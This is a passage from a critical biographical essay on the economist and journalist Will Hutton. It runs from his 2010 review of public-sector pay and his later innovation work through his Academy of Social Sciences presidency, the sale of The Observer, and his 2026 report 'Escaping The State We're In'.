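Later events have counted against that answer. China's economy roughly tripled between 2007 and 2024, on official figures, and its companies became the world's largest makers of electric cars and batteries. The party tightened its control in those years, and in 2018 it removed the limit on presidential terms. Hutton was right about the imbalances. Household consumption is still unusually low, debt has risen steeply, and the property developer Evergrande defaulted in 2021 after a long building boom. Growth has slowed to about 5 per cent. But Hutton overestimated how soon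 these weaknesses would limit growth and underestimated how inventive firms could be under one-party rule.

Hutton's publishers date *The World We're In* to 2002, *The Writing on the Wall* to 2007 and *Them and Us*, his next book, to 2010. Hertford College gives 2000, 2008 and 2011, and the last two of these dates probably come from paperback editions.

### Fairness and public pay

The financial crisis led Hutton to renew his criticism of the City. In an *Observer* column quoted in Barnett's *Degenerate Britain*, he complained that "little people's taxes are underwriting the mistakes of big people". He developed this complaint into a theory of fairness in *Them and Us* (2010), arguing that people should be rewarded in proportion to what they contribute and that society should protect them from undeserved bad luck. A Times Higher Education article, also titled *Them and Us* (2010), repeats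 one of his comparisons. Ben Parkinson, a soldier who lost both legs in Afghanistan, was offered about £150,000 in compensation, while Eric Nicoli left the record company EMI with almost £3m after failing to revive it.

A reviewer for LSE objected that the book, ostensibly about fairness, is really about finance, with three chapters and well over a hundred pages attacking the banks. The theory also has a problem, because someone has to measure each person's contribution, and before 2008 many bankers sincerely believed that their bonuses measured theirs.

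Hutton soon had to apply the theory, when the new prime minister, David Cameron, appointed him in May 2010 to review pay at the top of the public sector. The government wanted him to consider a rule that no public sector manager could earn more than 20 times as much as the lowest-paid person in the same organisation. The Institute for Government's *A tale of two Huttons* discusses his review alongside another on public sector pensions, by the Labour peer Lord Hutton.

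In late 2010 a full-time worker on the minimum wage of £5.93 an hour earned about £11,400 a year. Under the 20-to-1 limit, an organisation with a worker on that wage could have paid its chief executive up to £228,000, which was more than most public bodies paid. The rule was also easy to get round. If the organisation contracted out its cleaning and its lowest remaining salary was £15,000, the limit would rise to £300,000 without any increase in the cleaners' pay.

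In his interim report in December 2010, Hutton noted that executive pay in the FTSE 100, Britain's largest listed companies, had more than doubled since 1999, but said this did not justify high salaries in public service. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism complained in *Hutton report fails to address the burning question* (2010) that he was stating the obvious and had avoided asking whether the country could still afford six-figure salaries. In his final report in March 2011, Hutton rejected the 20:1 cap because it would affect few people and encourage avoidance. He recommended that public bodies publish the ratio of top pay to the median, the pay of the person in the middle, which is harder to manipulate by moving a few low-paid jobs. He also proposed "earn-back" pay, under which an executive on £150,000 might, for example, put £15,000 at risk each year and receive it only after meeting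 agreed objectives.

The government adopted the disclosure of pay ratios but little else. Central government bodies began publishing the ratio in their accounts for 2011–12, and the Localism Act of 2011 made councils in England and Wales publish an annual statement of their pay policy. Earn-back never became general practice. Since 2019 large listed companies have also had to report how their chief executive's pay compares with that of their employees, a rule close to Hutton's thinking. Publishing a ratio gives staff and voters a figure to argue about, although it does not reduce the ratio itself.

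### Innovation and AI

Hutton's interest in new industries went back to a study that The Work Foundation carried out for the Labour government in 2007. Ministers wanted to know what drove growth in the creative industries, from publishing and film to design and software. *Staying Ahead* found that these industries made up 7.3 per cent of the economy and were growing about twice as fast as the rest. That share depended heavily on including software, much of which has little to do with the arts. The government responded in 2008 with *Creative Britain*, a strategy that promised up to 5,000 apprenticeships a year by 2013.

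In 2011 Hutton co-founded the Big Innovation Centre, which began as a joint initiative of the foundation and Lancaster University. That November it published a report by Hutton and Ken Peasnell, of Lancaster's Management School, with a plan to make lending to small and medium-sized firms more attractive to banks. subtext noted that the foundation's reports did not go through peer review, and doubted whether banks were rational enough to respond as the plan assumed.

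*How Good We Can Be* (2015) describes the economy Hutton hoped such work would produce. Britain would become the world's leading "smart society", with universities at its centre. The state would develop new technologies with industry and share ownership of them through the Shareholder Executive, the office that managed its stakes in companies. A *Times Higher Education* review found many of these ideas depressingly familiar. Hutton had even borrowed the "eight great technologies" of David Willetts, the former universities minister, who had dismissed stakeholding as an alien import in the 1990s. The reviewer had a point, though the programme may have been easier to carry out because two old opponents agreed on it.

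The following year Hutton took up artificial intelligence with Birgitte Andersen, the economist who ran the Big Innovation Centre. *What's the Purpose of Britain?* was a "provocation" that they prepared and edited for fringe meetings at the party conferences. Its subtitle, *Think Artificial Intelligence and Innovation Capitalism*, adds AI to the case he had made in 2015 for an economy built around innovation. From 2017 the centre had a more lasting role in AI as secretariat to Parliament's all-party group on the subject, which brings MPs and peers together with researchers and companies.

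### Oxford and Brexit

Hutton became principal of Hertford College in 2011 and, according to the college, retired in August 2020. An Oxford principal chairs the college's governing body but cannot give its fellows orders, so it is hard to separate his achievements from theirs. The best-known change of his time came in 2014, when the college marked forty years since it first admitted women by replacing the portraits of men in its dining hall with photographs of women connected with the college.

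He also chaired an independent commission on university fees from 2012 to 2015. In 2010 The Work Foundation had said the government's "only option" was to raise them, and in 2012 the maximum in England rose to £9,000 a year. The commission found little sign that this had put off school-leavers from poorer areas, but the numbers of part-time and mature students had fallen sharply.

Hutton was also a trustee of the Scott Trust until 2017, so he helped oversee the newspaper that published his column. He probably joined in 2004, when *Press Gazette* reported his appointment, although Hertford College dates it to 2006. The trust became a limited company in 2008.

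Hutton responded to the vote to leave the European Union with *Saving Britain* (2018), written with the Labour peer Andrew Adonis. Hutton and Adonis argue that Brexit was largely a protest against problems made in Britain, such as insecure work, neglected towns and an overcentralised state. They wanted Britain to fix these problems, stay in the EU and hold another referendum. Their diagnosis gives too little weight to what Leave voters said they wanted. In Lord Ashcroft's poll on referendum day, nearly half of Leave voters said their main reason was the principle that Britain should make its own decisions, and a third chose control of immigration and borders. Better jobs and more powerful cities would not have met either demand. The Conservatives won the election of December 2019 on a promise to "get Brexit done", and Britain left the EU the following month.

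## The Academy of Social Sciences, a new book and the Observer column, 2020–2026

Ten months after retiring from Hertford College, Hutton became president of the Academy of Social Sciences, a charity that promotes subjects such as economics, law, psychology and geography. It elects leading researchers and practitioners as Fellows, and its members also include 47 learned societies for particular disciplines. The president is the Academy's public face and chairs its board, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees ACADEMY OF SOCIAL SCIENCES*. A chief executive runs it day to day.

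Hutton succeeded Roger Goodman as president of the Academy of Social Sciences on 17 June 2021. Social Science Space's *Will Hutton on the State of Social Science* (2022) gives his term as six years, so it should end in June 2027. He was still president on 3 September 2026, when the Academy of Social Sciences (2026) welcomed 74 new Fellows and put the total at 1,750.

### The case for social science

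At the start of his presidency, Hutton used *A make-or-break decade* to call for a chief government social scientist, supported by a group of advisers modelled on Sage, the scientific committee that advised ministers during the pandemic. The group could study, for example, what would persuade people from different backgrounds to isolate after a positive Covid test. Testing slows an epidemic only if infected people then stay at home, which someone without sick pay may not be able to afford. Sage already had a subgroup of behavioural scientists who gave ministers some of this advice, but Hutton wanted it to carry more weight and to cover subjects such as "levelling up", the government's plan to narrow the gaps between regions.

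He told Social Science Space in 2022 that social science had probably reached only 20 or 30 on a scale where 100 meant full recognition. He also said the Academy was 40 years old, although it celebrated its 25th anniversary in 2024. Both ages are defensible, because learned societies formed an association in 1982 and turned it into an academy in 1999.

In December 2025 the Academy published a study of how Whitehall uses evidence. The study drew on interviews with more than 40 senior figures and made 12 recommendations. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Annual Review 2025* (2025) reports that about 80 per cent of the subjects on which departments ask for research relate significantly to social science, but that Whitehall's arrangements for using it are insufficient. The Academy represents the people departments would consult or hire, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The study's findings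 also suggest that Whitehall had changed little since Hutton's first appeal.

Hutton hosts the Academy's podcast, *The We Society*, which had over 435,000 listens across nine series by the end of 2025. The ninth series reached the top of Apple's science and social science charts.

The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, mocked his appointment in *A recommendation for Will Hutton in his new job*, which likened him to Widmerpool, the careerist in Anthony Powell's novels who keeps rising for no obvious reason. More seriously, the post wanted researchers studying inequality to compare what people can consume, because £25,000 goes further in Leicester than in London and poor households also receive free schooling and health care. It cited a Trades Union Congress report in which well-off households had 12 times the market income of poor ones, but only four times the consumption once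 public services were counted.

This is a fair way to compare living standards, and the Office for National Statistics already publishes income figures that include public services. It works less well for wealth, where the institute wanted to count the value of lifetime health care. People cannot sell a right to hospital treatment or leave it to their children, and it gives them no say over a company. Counting it as wealth would hide the economic power that Hutton mainly objects to.

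Inequality is also the main concern of the Fairness Foundation, a charity founded by the hi-fi retailer Julian Richer. Hertford College dates Hutton's role at the charity to 2022, but he signed the introduction to the foundation's *The Fair Necessities* (2021) as chair of its editorial board in November 2021. He probably moved from that board to the advisory board in 2022.

### This Time No Mistakes

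Hutton published *This Time No Mistakes* in April 2024, when Labour was clearly about to return to power. In an LSE review with the same title, Stephens (2024) counts seven chapters of diagnosis and six of remedies. Hutton presents a history of missed chances, in which either liberals or socialists usually had the right answer to Britain's problems, but they were too divided or too timid to act on it.

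Hutton's liberal heroes are the "New Liberals" of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, such as Thomas Hill Green and Leonard Hobhouse, who held that people can make good use of freedom only in a society that supports them. The Liberal governments of 1906–14 drew on these ideas when they introduced national insurance. In the Depression Keynes had a plan to reduce unemployment, but Ramsay MacDonald's Labour government stuck to orthodox finance. Clement Attlee's government joined the two traditions after 1945 by building a largely liberal welfare state in the name of socialism. Eagleton, in *Stakeholder Capitalism Again*, adds that Hutton criticises even Attlee, for not addressing the economy's deeper weaknesses and for calling the welfare state socialist, which made it easy for the right to attack.

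Some of Hutton's history is too kind to early capitalism. He notes that English companies once had to declare a purpose when they incorporated, and believes this helped to align private values with social ones. But the East India Company and the slave-trading Royal African Company had charters too, so requiring a company to state its purpose did not ensure that the purpose was good.

Hutton calls his philosophy a union of the "I" and the "We". In a lecture summarised in the Academy of Social Sciences' *Watch now* (2024), he described a social floor, a minimum of income, housing, education, nutrition and health care below which nobody could fall. Above it would be "ladders of opportunity" for people to climb by their own efforts. The floor and the ladders depend on each other, because someone with no savings and an insecure tenancy can hardly give up a wage to retrain, and the country can't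 pay for the floor unless people climb the ladders.

Stephens liked the idea but thought Hutton had not developed it. The chapter on the "We society" is the shortest in the book, and its discussion of living a life one values is close to the work of the economist Amartya Sen, who judges societies by what people are able to do and be. Two years later, in the report *Escaping The State We’re In*, Hutton (2026) wrote that people must earn their rights by carrying out duties. He doesn't explain what happens to people who refuse those duties, although a floor that nobody can fall through would have to support them too.

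The remedies include a sovereign wealth fund, legal duties on companies to serve society, better jobs, more power for local government and a statutory commission on standards in politics. Stephens complained that Hutton gives a new government little help in deciding what to do first. Hutton calls the work "a generational task" but expects obvious improvements within one parliament.

### Crowding in

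Much of this programme depends on Hutton's claim that public investment encourages private investment, or "crowds it in", as he told Snoddy. Economists have long worried that public investment crowds out private investment, because the government competes with firms for loans, workers and materials.

Public investment can encourage private investment or discourage it. Suppose a developer could build homes for £50m but sell them for only £48m. It would leave the site empty. If the government opens a railway station nearby and the homes would now sell for £60m, the developer builds them, and public money has brought in £50m of private investment. But if work on the station takes up the local builders and raises the cost of the homes to £62m, the site stays empty. The outcome depends partly on how useful the station is and partly on how many builders were looking for work.

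The evidence fits this picture. In a 2015 study for the International Monetary Fund, Abdul Abiad, Davide Furceri and Petia Topalova looked at 17 rich economies since 1985. To separate cause from effect, they compared what governments invested with what they had been expected to invest. Unexpected public investment raised output and private investment, and output rose most when the economy had spare capacity and when governments chose projects well. Britain lacked spare capacity in 2024. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, expected Labour's first budget, which raised public investment, to crowd out some private investment over the next few years.

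At the launch of Hutton's 2026 report, Ravi Gurumurthy, head of the innovation charity Nesta, gave an example that supported Hutton's argument. The low-carbon share of Britain's electricity system rose from 20 per cent in 2010 to about 65 per cent. Private companies built most of the wind farms after the government guaranteed them a price for their power. Customers paid for much of that guarantee through their bills.

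Hutton's claim is therefore right for good projects in a slack economy, the case his Keynesian theory of 1986 was about, but too strong as a general rule. His argument would have been easiest to act on in the 2010s, when the government could borrow very cheaply. By 2026 he accepted the limits himself, writing that Britain had to keep its fiscal rules, although he wanted to reform them, because foreign investors hold about 30 per cent of the national debt and could stop buying.

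### Starmer's government

Keir Starmer attended the book's launch as leader of the opposition and said he had read all of it. According to Hutton, he called it "brilliant". Labour won a landslide in July 2024, and that autumn Hutton wrote that it had made "more mistakes in its first 100 days than any postwar government". The verdict seems overdone, since he told Snoddy that most of the mistakes were "second order", such as ministers accepting free tickets and suits. He complained mainly that Starmer ran a "managerial party" without a philosophy. He thought child poverty should have come first when money was short. But he gave the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, credit for guaranteeing bank lending to public projects.

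Eagleton had anticipated this in *New Left Review* just before the election. He said Hutton was treating Starmer as he had once treated Blair, as a leader who would carry out Hutton's ideas, and that history seemed to be repeating itself.

By the following summer Hutton was more sympathetic. In *Labour must exploit the advantage of power — or lose it* (Hutton, 2025), he praised the government's ten-year plan for the health service, its industrial strategy and its closer defence ties with Europe. He thought it got "zero credit" because it defended itself by talking about stability and pragmatism, which nobody opposes or gets excited about. He wanted ministers to say openly that Thatcherism had failed. He wrote that Blair's government had succeeded partly because it was willing to argue about ideas, though a year earlier, in *This Time No Mistakes*, he had criticised Blair's government for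 hesitating to offer a new public philosophy. Starmer's government also had more concrete problems. It had taken winter fuel payments away from most pensioners in 2024 and restored them to most of those affected in 2025, and a clearer philosophy would not have made the cut popular.

### The sale of The Observer

In autumn 2024 the Scott Trust was negotiating to sell *The Observer* to Tortoise Media, a news start-up founded by James Harding, a former editor of *The Times*. Hutton told Snoddy that the trust had neglected the paper, which it had bought intending to keep "in perpetuity". He doubted that the trust needed to sell, since it had reserves of £1.3bn. If it did sell, he wanted it to keep a minority stake and readers to own perhaps 5 to 10 per cent.

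That November he and five other former editors asked the trust to pause the sale (Ponsford, 2024, *Six former editors urge Scott Trust not to 'gamble'*). Their letter called the plan "a throw of the dice" (quoted in The New World, *Scott Trust not yet sold on Observer deal*). The six did not all agree about the buyer. Roger Alton, Hutton's successor as editor, had supported Tortoise's bid a month before he signed the letter (Ponsford, 2024, *Tortoise is 'ideal owner' for Observer says former editor Roger Alton*). Journalists at both papers held two 48-hour strikes.

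The Guardian's owner had agreed in principle to sell the Observer to Tortoise by 6 December 2024, when The Irish Times reported it in *Guardian owner agrees Observer sale to Tortoise for £25m investment* (2024). Tobitt's *Tortoise-Observer deal signed and Lucy Rock named print editor* gives the later date of 10 December. The two sides signed on 18 December, and Tortoise took over in April 2025.

Tortoise paid in cash and shares and promised to invest £25m over five years. The trust put in £5m of that money in return for 9 per cent of Tortoise and a seat on its board, which valued the merged company at £55m. Tortoise also agreed to buy printing, distribution and marketing services from the *Guardian*'s owner for five years. The analyst Alex DeGroote told Tobitt that the trust had overpaid for its shares, because Tortoise was worth about £6m and *The Observer* about £16m. If the £55m includes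 the new investment, that explains part of the difference between it and DeGroote's total of about £22m.

Hutton had a good case on the finances. *The Observer* made £3m in the year to August 2024 before its share of the group's common costs, and a loss after them. The group would still have to pay for offices and managers that also serve the *Guardian* after the Sunday paper left, so the trust would save less than that loss suggests. But the paper's contribution to common costs would not have paid for the separate website that Tortoise planned. The final terms were fairly close to Hutton's second choice, though they gave readers no stake, and he kept writing for the paper under its new owner.

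### The Growth Trilogy and a return to 1995

Since 2015 Hutton has co-chaired the Purposeful Company, a group that wants firms to organise themselves around a purpose and treat profit as a result of serving it. In 2025 the group published *The Growth Trilogy*, three papers on why so few British start-ups become large British companies. Hutton used its findings in *Escaping The State We're In*, which he wrote for the Fairness Foundation and launched in Parliament on 19 March 2026.

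The diagnosis is that Britain has Europe's largest venture capital industry and at least 800 venture-backed technology firms with yearly sales above $25m, but little of the money comes from British pension funds. When a growing firm needs more capital, it turns to American investors, who often acquire a majority of the shares and later sell to an American buyer. The trilogy estimates that each sale to a foreign company costs Britain $5bn over a decade. Hutton counts about 1,200 such sales between 2011 and 2021 and puts the total loss by 2026 at nearly $1 trillion.

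These figures are inconsistent. A loss of $5bn on each of 1,200 sales would come to $6 trillion, more than a year's output of the British economy, while a total of $1 trillion implies an average of about $830m. Any such estimate also depends on a guess about how a firm would have done under British owners. The chip designer Arm still has its headquarters in Cambridge ten years after the Japanese group SoftBank bought it, although it chose New York over London when it returned to the stock market. Britain probably loses something when its firms are sold abroad, but these figures are not a reliable measure of how much.

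In his column four days before the launch, Hutton (2026), in *We can escape the state we're in*, wrote that Britain was now where he had feared in 1996 it would be. (He counts thirty years from the paperback of *The State We're In*.) The remedies have changed more than he lets on. In 1995 he admired the way Germany and Japan protected established firms from financial pressure. By 2026 he was complaining that Britain's top companies had hardly changed in 30 years, and he wanted more "creative destruction", in which new firms drive out old ones. His main proposals were:

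| Subject | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Growing firms | Increase investment fivefold, with more from state funds and public contracts |
| Pension funds | Create at least a dozen funds of £50bn to £100bn by 2028, and tie tax relief to holding British shares |
| State pension | Replace the "triple lock" with an average |
| Defence | Sell about £30bn of bonds free of inheritance tax |
| Utilities | Put public benefit above profit in each company's constitution |
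| Europe | Set up a shared zone for technology firms, with common rules and one labour market |
| Work | Adopt Danish "flexicurity", with unions managing retraining |

Under the pension proposal, a fund might have to hold 12.5 per cent of its quoted shares in British companies to qualify for tax relief. Britain accounts for less than 5 per cent of the value of the world's stock markets, so savers would be betting heavily on their own country. Hutton points out that share prices are higher in countries where local investors own more of the market. But this may be because investors keep their money at home when local companies are doing well.

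The triple lock raises the state pension each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation and 2.5 per cent. Hutton would use the average of the three, and cites an estimate that this would now be saving £21bn a year if it had started in 2010. He says pensions would still grow in real terms, but the formula does not guarantee it. For the April 2023 increase, the figures were 5.5, 10.1 and 2.5 per cent, so pensions rose by 10.1 per cent. The average would have given 6 per cent and left pensioners about 4 per cent worse off after inflation.

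The defence bonds, an idea Hutton takes from Sir Nicholas Lyons, a former lord mayor of London, fit badly with a report about fairness. At an interest rate 2 points below normal, the government would save £600m a year on £30bn of bonds, or £15bn over 25 years. If every bond were inherited once, from an estate that would otherwise pay 40 per cent tax on it, the government would lose £12bn in inheritance tax. The government might therefore come out ahead, but only a small minority of estates pay inheritance tax, so the tax break would go to the richest families.

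His evidence on water companies is better, though incomplete. Severn Trent, which is listed on the stock market, was the only one of nine English companies to earn the top environmental rating every year from 2021 to 2025, while private owners loaded Thames Water with debt. But South West Water, whose parent company Pennon is also listed, received one of the worst ratings in 2021.

Hutton discusses artificial intelligence (AI) mainly in terms of its effect on work. His 2016 paper with Birgitte Andersen had focused on AI, but he now stressed that "tech" also includes robotics, quantum computing and life sciences, where British firms have good prospects. He wrote that AI can help employees do more, or can reduce their work to routines and then eliminate it. He wanted trade unions to press employers to use AI to help employees, and to manage retraining for workers whose skills become outdated.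 About two-thirds of Danish employees belong to a union, compared with just over a fifth in Britain and a far smaller share in its private sector. British unions would therefore have no members in many of the offices where AI is changing jobs.

Business received the report warmly. The Fairness Foundation's *Escaping The State We're In* (2026) includes praise from Rain Newton-Smith, head of the CBI, some of whose members had resisted stakeholding in the 1990s. She had also commented on Hutton's drafts, so she was not judging the report as an outsider. Its proposals would require less of large companies than those in his 1995 book.

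Hutton had written it for a government with three years left before an election, which he urged to strengthen Number 10 and give the public a clearer sense of direction. Andy Burnham became prime minister that July. Two days later, McTague (2026) warned him in *Andy Burnham can't do both* that he could not stand for both continuity and change, as his predecessors had tried to.
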